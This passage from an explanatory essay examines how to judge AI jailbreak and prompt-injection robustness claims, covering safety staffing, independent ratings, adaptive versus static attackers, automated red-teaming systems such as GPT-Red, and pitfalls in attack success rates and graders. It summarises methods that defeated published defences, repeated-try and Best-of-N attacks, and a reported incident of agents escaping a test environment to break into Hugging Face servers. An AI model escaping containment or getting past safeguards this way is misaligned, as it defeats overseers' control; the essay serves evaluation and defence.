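Anthropic gave no absolute number, so ten people may have become twenty, or a hundred may have become two hundred. The transfers also came late. If a team of constant size had worked on the safeguards for a year and then doubled for the last month, the total effort would have been 13 months per original member instead of 12, an increase of about 8%. Newcomers would have spent some of that month learning the system. (The year is only an assumption. A team that had started two months before launch would have gained 50%.)

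The statement does support the more modest conclusion that Anthropic could move skilled people quickly and thought the safeguards important enough to take them from other work. However, the company made the statement in a post defending those safeguards.

Amazon's researchers had found their bypass by 11 June, two days after the launch. The extra staff had therefore not closed every gap, though Anthropic never claimed they had. The extra staff may still have made the safeguards stronger. Testing this would require running the same attacks on the safeguards from before and after the transfers, and Anthropic's post contains no such comparison. The bypass is also consistent with the company's claim that testers found no universal jailbreak before launch, but that evidence would be equally good however many people had built the safeguards.

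A before-and-after comparison would need care, because Anthropic also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many more probably harmless requests than at any earlier launch. A stricter setting stops more attacks and takes far less labour than building a better classifier. If Fable 5 proved harder to break than its predecessors, the setting might explain much of the difference. A fair test of the staff's contribution would compare the two versions at the same rate of wrongly refused requests.

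### Staffing and robustness in the AI Safety Index

Another way to test the inference is to check whether companies with larger safety teams get better independent ratings, such as those in the AI Safety Index. For the index, seven outside experts graded the nine companies across six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, six days before Fable 5 came out.

The index won't work for this purpose, partly because headcounts are missing and partly because its reviewers consider safety teams when grading. They slightly raised the safety framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because both have dedicated safety teams, though each still got a D-. They also criticised xAI, where the Future of Life Institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If companies with safety teams scored higher, that would partly reflect how the reviewers grade.

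The robustness entries belong to a domain called Current Harms, in which Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and one reviewer credited it with "good benchmark robustness". Four of the nine indicators are standard benchmarks, and others cover watermarking, privacy, safety incidents, military use and whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. None measures how long a skilled attacker needs to break the deployed product. Z.ai's C- in this domain is better than Meta's D-, but reviewers marked Meta down over harm to children, so the grades do not show which company's models better resist jailbreaks.

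The institute advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a lower bound. But a model's adversarial robustness can be lower than its benchmark score suggests, because a model can refuse every question in a fixed set and still comply when an attacker rewords one.

### The case for counting staff anyway

Maintaining safeguards requires people to invent attacks, read incoming reports, retrain classifiers and investigate suspicious accounts. The UK institute found that specific investment in defences drives most of the gains, which suggests that this work matters. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced it within 19 days, while also negotiating with the government. A company with no staff to spare would probably have taken longer or released a worse one.

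A very small safety team is more informative than a large one, because some tasks need a minimum number of people. Anthropic is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and closer to five or six with holidays. If xAI really had two or three safety staff in March, they could not have provided that coverage on their own. Other employees might have covered the remaining hours, but a buyer or regulator would have good reason to ask which employees did so.

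Above that minimum, how a team is organised may matter more than its size. Z.ai, with its "10+" people, told the Future of Life Institute that it had successfully tested rolling a model back worldwide within 12 hours, had held an emergency drill in the past year, and keeps a duty roster day and night. The institute could not verify these answers, but they are more useful than the headcount because an inspector could check each of them.

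### Whether staff can report bad news

A large safety team improves robustness only if managers hear about the weaknesses it finds and act on them, and outsiders benefit only if they learn of the unwelcome findings too. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

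OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but did not disclose them.

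In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said on X that OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had granted the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

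The public evidence doesn't settle who is right about the reasons for the dismissals, because OpenAI has published no specifics and the former employees are describing their own conduct. Even if all three broke a rule, colleagues who cannot tell which rule it was may decide that talking to outside testers is too risky. Korbak and colleagues report that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request seems reasonable whichever side is right, and OpenAI could meet it without revealing anything personal. The three also fear that the company will use the dismissals to restrict METR's access. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

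The three dismissals are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because none of the people dismissed describes stopping jailbreaks as their main work. Wang did co-lead OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe. If Olson's estimate is right, the dismissals reduced OpenAI's safety staff by about 1.5%. Any damage would come from a change in what the remaining staff feel able to report, and headcount doesn't measure that.

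Written protections for whistleblowers are only partly reassuring. As of June, only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies, had published a whistleblowing policy, and the institute's reviewers had already judged OpenAI's record inconsistent with its policy.

### Records to ask for instead

Anyone judging whether a safety team is doing its job can ask for records of what it has achieved, starting with how long it takes to fix reported problems. This time should be measured from the arrival of a report until someone outside the repair team has tried the same attack, and some variations on it, without success. A developer should publish the median, the slowest case and the number of reports still open, because a single fast repair under government pressure is hardly typical.

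Information about test coverage is just as useful. Fable 5 is available in a chat app, in a coding tool and directly through Anthropic's developer platform, and its safeguards cover several kinds of forbidden request. A developer could publish a table of the hours testers spent on each combination of product and kind of request. A detailed enough table for June would have shown whether anyone had tried to get security findings out of Fable 5 through ordinary-looking repair work, as Amazon's researchers did.

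Findings by outsiders are a check on the safety team itself, if the outsiders can publish them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, but may publish freely on tests they run independently on the released model. Anthropic now invites reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. It wants itself and its partners to find major jailbreaks before anyone else does, and it could publish how often they do.

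Those records would also allow a rough estimate of how many weaknesses everyone has missed. Suppose the developer's team has found 40 ways past a safeguard, and outsiders working separately have found 20, of which 10 were already on the team's list. The team had found half of what the outsiders found, so a first guess is that it has found half of all the weaknesses. There would then be 80 in total, of which 50 are known and 30 are not. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. A developer that doubles its team could repeat the exercise a few months later, with equally skilled outsiders, and see whether the team's share has risen.

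## Choosing attackers strong enough for the test to count

The number of weaknesses testers find depends on their skill, and the weakest testers only replay old attacks. Developers and researchers often run a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections against a new safeguard, because this static test is easy to run and applies the same attacks to every system. But it also tends to overstate robustness, sometimes enormously.

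Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They ran GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, as an agent in 80 simulated office and travel scenarios, and planted a standard injection from a public benchmark in the material it read. The injection never worked, either on the undefended model or with any of seven added defences, so anyone testing one of those defences with that injection alone could have reported perfect protection. Then an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure tried the same scenarios and hijacked the undefended model in 75% of them.

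Attacks become well known by working against older models, and developers then train newer models to resist them. A list of well-known attacks therefore contains the ones that current systems are most likely to have been trained to resist. Adding more attacks to the list may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of red-team attacks can turn out to be one attack repeated many times, and that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

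### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of that defence and is limited only by the threat model.

Suppose the publisher of the detective novel adds a filter that blocks any answer containing the murderer's name. A static tester repeats the old request about the school play, the filter catches the name, and the publisher declares the problem solved. An adaptive tester knows what the filter looks for and asks for the murderer's profession instead. If the publisher then improves the filter, the tester has to design a new attack for the new version, because the question about the profession was designed for the old one. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data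 that researchers keep back until a model is finished.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network, though none came with a mathematical proof. The usual attacks of the time followed the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels increase the network's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, some by adding randomness and others through processing steps that have no usable gradient. Altered pictures that fooled the network still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them.

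Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around the missing gradient and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, always within the threat model of the original paper. One defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero under the new attack, though its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The two defences that held up both trained the network on altered pictures, and the network with the stronger defence still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

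### Twelve defences for language models

Seven years later, Nasr and colleagues found that researchers working on language models had largely forgotten this lesson. The team, with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 recent defences of four kinds and attacked each again.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How it is supposed to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
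| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text reminds the model what to trust or refuse | 95% or more against all three |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 90% to 94% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
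| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden check relies on something the attacker should not know | Over 80% on a different measure for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

The team used four kinds of attacker, all of which repeatedly propose attacks, score the results, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. Gradient attackers calculate their revisions from the model's internals. Reinforcement-learning attackers are language models trained to write better attacks through rewards for successful ones. Search attackers keep a pool of attempts and have a language model rewrite the best ones. The remaining attackers are people. For each defence, the team chose the attackers it thought most likely to succeed.

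The human attackers came from an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's actions live, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. Together, they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search attacker also tried, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them. Much of the human advantage came from having many people try. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

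The paper tested Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search attacker succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure overstates Spotlighting's benefit, because it comes from a model that had already been trained specifically to resist injections and that fell to only 5% of static attacks without Spotlighting. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack, which worked 30% of the time without a defence and 28% with Spotlighting.

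PIGuard cut the search attacker's success on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting, a prompting defence, reduced the attacker's success from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits their results for the other three models but not for GPT-5 Mini. A 28-point drop is large for 80 scenarios, although their search results varied a lot from run to run. They expect that a bigger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini nearly every time, which may well be right, but they did not test it.

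The researchers also left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads untrusted material, because the attack would fail against them by design in most of the chosen scenarios. The 12 defences tested are therefore not a fair sample of everything a developer could build, although the omitted defences suit only some tasks.

### Access, knowledge and the choice between people and programs

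A tester can have full access to a model's internals, see its scores (such as how confident a classifier is that a text is harmful), or see only what an ordinary user sees. For a model with published weights, full access is the only realistic choice, because every attacker has it. For a closed product, giving the tester only a user's view comes closest to a real attack, but extra access lets a tester with 40 hours stand in for an attacker with far more time. For example, if a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and two attempts score 0.51 and 0.99, a tester who sees the scores knows to work on the first instead of having to guess between two blocked attempts.

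Nasr and colleagues gave their search attacker the filters' scores, so their filtering results apply to attackers who get more feedback than many products provide. But hiding the scores may not protect a system for long. The UK AI Security Institute has built an automated attack that relies only on whether the system blocks an input, and it produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

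Attackers can ignore access they don't need, so in principle more access never weakens them. But text attacks that use the model's internals have been unreliable in practice, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that don't use them. AI agents may be changing this. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with full access devised new attack algorithms against an open-weight safety classifier. The best succeeded on up to 80% of held-back questions about weapons of mass destruction, while existing algorithms succeeded on at most 50%.

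Testers also need to decide how much the attacker knows about the defence. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know a system's design, because designs leak and, unlike passwords, are hard to replace. In MELON, the search attacker succeeded against one model 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. An uninformed test still fairly represents the attacks a system faces at launch. A developer who runs both kinds of test and publishes the difference in results lets readers see how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

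Human attackers can invent approaches that automated attackers weren't searching for, but they are expensive and vary greatly in skill. Automated attackers don't tire, and a developer can run the same one against two versions of a safeguard to see which is stronger. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. However, automated attackers learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker raised its score just by repeating a phrase many times, so the team checked all its successful attacks by hand.

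### When a limited budget is the right one

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. Good encryption depends on calculations that no existing technology could finish, and a defence that a cluster of rented processors can beat in a day has no such protection. Athalye and colleagues make the same argument, noting that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

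Even a strict query budget would have exposed most of these weaknesses. The search attacker had at most 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. When it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 on undefended Gemini, 14 with Spotlighting, and 110 in the hardest combination of model and defence.

A stronger objection is that most of the 12 defences were research proposals, and the team evaluated them mainly one at a time, whereas a commercial product may have several layers of safeguards. Each failed attempt on such a product gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The models would fail an unlimited test at both dates. But the later attacker is exposed for 42 times as long, which could matter a great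 deal if the developer can spot and ban attackers within an hour.

A test that limits the attacker's budget is therefore appropriate when the robustness claim specifies a budget and something in the real world enforces it. Limits on attempts against a live product do not always enforce it, because an attacker may be able to practise elsewhere. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI set against an AI-run vending machine in its office. The attacker did nearly all of its work on a simulation, so a limit on messages to the real machine would not have covered that work. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

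Budgets also have to account for attackers sharing what they find. If a universal jailbreak costs $20,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $20 per user. Attacks are also getting cheaper. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an autonomous agent spent less than $120 to find attack strategies that worked across five families of models. A budget that represented a skilled team last year may represent a hobbyist now, so budget-limited results have to be reported with the date of the test.

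### New defences under adaptive attack

Researchers who propose defences now face more pressure to test them against adaptive attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It also reports that Schwinn and Geisler needed only three changes to the attack in the original evaluation to break both released Circuit Breakers models every time.

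*AutoDojo* (2026) provides researchers with an adaptive attack that takes few resources to run, and applies it to ten defences. PIGuard blocked every static attack on GPT-4o Mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues' attacker had succeeded against the same defence 49% to 71% of the time. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but PIGuard's apparent robustness may depend a good deal on how hard the attacker tries. Some of the ten defences still gave protection, especially those built into the design of the surrounding system.

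*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) follows Athalye and colleagues' rule about finished defences. After completing a guard for AI agents, its developers ran their attack loop again with the guard in place. Success at stealing private data fell from 43.3% to 8.3%. In the hardest of the six categories, success fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%, so an average across categories would have hidden a serious weakness. The attacker had only three rounds to refine its attacks and might do better with more.

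In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery did best, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. But such code works best when the developer knows exactly what must not get out, as with a password. A similar check for dangerous chemistry would be much harder to write, because a model can explain the same chemistry in many different ways.

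*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defence that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. It reports that attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. An attacker who adapts can always fall back on the old attack, so adapting should not lower the success rate. The drop may be noise, since the sample size was three, or the adaptive attack may have been weak. The result is encouraging but is not yet strong evidence that the defence is robust.

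Defences might also adapt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) notes that attackers learn from every blocked attempt but most defences don't, and proposes one that updates itself from the attacks it meets. Anyone testing such a system would have to state how much it had already learned and let the attackers try to corrupt what it learns.

### AI systems as attackers

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI used many defenders because, in earlier trials with only one, the attacker had often settled into a narrow range of attacks. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. The threat model was fairly realistic because GPT-Red could usually alter only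 one item that the defender would read, such as a web page, and had a limited number of queries. In training, though, it sometimes saw the defender's full response and scores, which few real attackers would see.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the system broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of prompt injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This is not directly comparable with the 2025 result, in which people beat the search attacker, because Nasr and colleagues credited the humans with a scenario if any participant broke it, while Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates. Part of GPT-Red's lead also comes from its access to the defender. The ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attempt, and did much better when it could try its attacks on the defender first. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack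 that GPT-Red would not consider.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the results show how much a robustness figure depends on the attacker:

- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a 2025 collection written by people, once a human had corrected one grading error. This was a static test.
- It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that a user types. But GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks for its training.
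- When GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks in the scenarios from the human comparison, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.
- On especially strong attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%. Grading errors account for some of the failures.

A buyer who saw only the 0.05% would think the model much more robust than one who saw the last result. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so a harder test would train it further against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure its success again. GPT-Red has also had less training with images, long conversations and jailbreaks for forbidden content, so any failure there would be weaker evidence of robustness.

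OpenAI does not share GPT-Red because criminals could use it, but outside testers have other options. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can make even small models substantially better at generating attacks, including attacks for goals that were not in their training. An independent tester with modest resources could therefore build an attacker that the developer has never trained its model against.

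### A checklist for judging the attackers

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence was merely frustrating the standard attacks. Other researchers then wrongly took the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the signs do not cover every case. Likewise, a bad answer to any of the questions below is a reason to discount a test, but good answers to all of them do not prove that the attackers were strong enough.

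- **Did the attackers work on the finished system?** Any later change to the safeguards calls for new attacks.
- **Did they know how the defence works?** If they didn't, the result may last only until the design leaks.
- **Could they break the same system with the defence switched off?** If they couldn't, their failure against the defence says little about it.
- **Did more access or more attempts help them?** If a better-equipped attacker did worse, something was probably wrong with the attack.
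- **Did they include both people and programs, and at least one attacker that the developer had not trained against?**
- **How much did they spend, including practice on copies, and were they still finding new breaks when they stopped?** If they were, the budget was too small to show where success would level off.
- **How many different techniques did they try?** Three techniques that each break a different third of the targets look mediocre separately, but an attacker who has all three breaks everything.
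- **Did a person check the scoring?** Automated judges can count useless answers as successes and miss real ones.
- **When did the test take place?** An attacker who was strong in 2025 may be weak by current standards.

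## Reading attack success rates

A test with well-chosen attackers usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. A rate of 1% may describe a system that any patient attacker can break in an afternoon, or one that almost nobody can break. To tell which, a reader has to know how many times the attackers tried, how the testers graded the results and what they counted as one attack.

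### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose each attack has the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and the attacks are independent. The chance that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean run still allows at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05. For small $p$, the solution is

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attacks all fail, that puts the success rate below about 1%. To show a rate below one in a million, a developer would need three million failed attacks in a row.

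In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the report of test results that comes with a new model) for Claude Opus 5. Professional red-teamers had written prompt injections for 129 browser scenarios, with ten tries in each. None succeeded when "auto mode" was on. This set of safeguards screens both what the agent reads and what it does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this result a big deal.

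With 1,290 failed attacks and no successes, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.23% per try. But ten tries in one scenario are far from independent, because a model that resists the first will probably resist the rest. Counting scenarios is safer, and 129 scenarios without a successful attack give an upper bound of 2.3%, or about one scenario in 43.

In May, according to VentureBeat, no attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 129 browser environments with safeguards on and "thinking" (reasoning before it answers) off. By the end of June, Anthropic had results for the same model with newer safeguards, and one of 1,290 tries had succeeded. This does not necessarily mean the safeguards got worse, because a true success rate of one in 2,000 would produce no successes in about half of tests that size.

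The bound also covers only attackers like the ones in the test. In Anthropic's September card, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan hijacked Opus 5 in 2.68% of 8,000 tries, with 200 tries in each of 40 coding scenarios. The textbook margin of error for that rate is about a third of a percentage point. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of tries on the same scenarios. No calculation from the first attacker's results could have predicted that, because the margin of error describes luck in the sampling and doesn't account for the attacker's skill.

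### One try and many tries

If each try has a chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 1% chance per try becomes about 10% over ten tries and 63% over 100, so an attacker who can keep trying may succeed even against a high blocking rate. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeats Anthropic's figure that its new classifier stops the Amazon technique "in over 99% of cases". If the cases were independent, someone who repeated the technique 100 times could have up to a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

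Repeated tries at a real attack are rarely independent. An attack that breaks each of 100 tasks 1% of the time has a single-try success rate of 1%, and so does an attack that always breaks one of the tasks and never breaks the other 99. After 100 tries at each task, the first attack will have broken about 63 tasks and the second only one.

Measured results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for up to 100 tries on a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The other rows come from Anthropic's September card and use a newer Gray Swan benchmark.

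| Model | Success on one try | Success within several tries | What independent tries would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% within 10, 6.5% within 15 | 5.8%, 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% within 10, 4.8% within 15 | 3.9%, 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% (0.07% before rounding) | 0.7% within 10, 1.0% within 15 | 0.7%, 1.0% |

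The independence formula works well for ten or fifteen tries but badly overestimates the success rate for a hundred, because by then the attacker has broken most of the easy targets and the rest may be close to unbreakable for them. A reader who has only the one-try figure can treat the formula's result as a rough upper bound, provided the attacker doesn't learn between tries.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the curve bends. The study put the same 100 harmful questions to versions of Meta's Llama 2 model at 49 settings for how random its answers are, and collected 49 answers per question at each setting. Success on one try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while success within 49 tries rose with randomness. Some questions that the model had always refused now got an occasional harmful answer, while others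 that it had usually answered got fewer. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but an attacker who could keep asking could succeed on many more questions.

Plain repetition can rival a sophisticated attack. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model each of 160 questions 50 times, with no jailbreak and with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough. Still, a developer who sends each harmful request only once does not test the easiest attack, which is to repeat the request. Best-of-N, a slightly stronger attack that makes a random change to the prompt on each try, is nearly as easy.

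An attacker using prompt injection can make many attempts without being persistent. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that obeys it. Suppose the success rate is 0.1%. If that means every email has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the agent each time it is read, the attacker can expect about one victim. If it means that one email in a thousand fools the agent every time, most emails will fail on every inbox, but an attacker who finds the one that works will hijack all thousand.

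*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to estimate failures at a scale too large to test. It starts from the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and studies how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. If the growth follows a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, a developer can extend the line to larger numbers of queries. For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 queries triggers the behaviour once in a million tries, and the worst of 10,000 triggers it once in 100,000. The line then predicts that the worst of a million queries would trigger it once in a thousand tries.

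The paper suggests such forecasts could extend to billions of queries. They depend on the test queries being representative of future ones, which is plausible for ordinary traffic but much less plausible for attackers' queries. The paper also mentions the alternative of deliberately searching for rare failures during testing, as red-teamers do.

### What added safeguards change

Anthropic's results for the stronger Gray Swan attacker show how much a safeguard's effect depends on the number of tries. The added safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. All four models had thinking on.

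| Model | Successful tries, no probes | Successful tries, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes cut the success rate of a single try from 91% to 18%, but an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. The 18% is the relevant figure for an attacker who gets one chance at a particular user, but the 40 out of 40 matters more if the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. Real attackers usually know less about the target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The 91% is therefore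 a poor guide to how often everyday attacks on Opus 5 succeed, but it shows that the earlier 2.68% came from a weak attacker.

The same card also reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flagged many of the coding requests, and that the older Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of them. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered, a result that *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) also stresses. The safeguard against malicious users therefore made honest users more vulnerable to prompt injection, because it sent their requests to a weaker model.

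The same thing probably happened to Opus 5. In July, without the fallback, the older Gray Swan attacker succeeded in 0.56% of tries. The September figure of 2.68% includes the fallback, which handled 57% of requests.

The 2,826 clean answers put an upper bound of about 0.1% on Fable 5.1's attack success rate, but only for requests that the classifier let through. The classifier may have removed the most dangerous injections before they reached the model. Testing Fable 5.1 without its cybersecurity classifier would show how it handles them. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the new model again shares one underlying model with a less restricted Mythos version. The question of which model answers flagged requests therefore still applies, although these numbers are for the older version.

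Rates also vary with the kind of work an agent does. Anthropic reports that, without added safeguards, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts on coding tasks, 0.82% on computer-use tasks and 29.7% on browsing tasks. With safeguards on, the browsing rate was zero. The attacks came from different sources, so part of the gap may reflect better attackers in the browser test. Even so, a buyer can learn very little about a browsing agent from a coding result.

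Small test sets make some of these figures less precise than they look. VentureBeat reports that the 78.6% rate for Opus 4.6 fell to 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match successful attacks in 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests used 14 scenarios. If this test did too, the result without safeguards is compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 95%.

### When the grader is wrong

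In large tests, another language model usually judges whether each attack succeeded. Its mistakes matter most when few attacks actually succeed.

Suppose two of 1,000 attack attempts succeed. The grader flags both, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 998 failures, or about ten. Only two of the 12 flagged answers are real successes, so the reported success rate is 1.2% when the true rate is 0.2%, even though the grader classified 99% of the answers correctly.

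Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real breaks that the grader catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

$$m = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

A tester who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve this for $\alpha$. But in the example, the number of false alarms could easily be four or sixteen instead of ten, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from zero to 0.8%. Having an expert read the 12 flagged answers is cheaper and more reliable.

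Missed breaks make the measured rate too low, and reviewing flagged answers doesn't reveal them. If a grader catches only 60% of real breaks, 300 attempts with no flagged breaks are equivalent to 180 with a grader that misses nothing, so the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.7%. Rereading a sample of the unflagged answers helps little if breaks are rare, because the sample will probably contain none. Testers can instead mix in answers they already know to be harmful and count how many the grader catches.

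A grader can also distort a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, it catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, for a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, for a measured rate of 60%. (These error rates can be calculated from the accuracy and the measured rates.) The grader's errors account for the whole difference, which makes the second system look clearly less safe.

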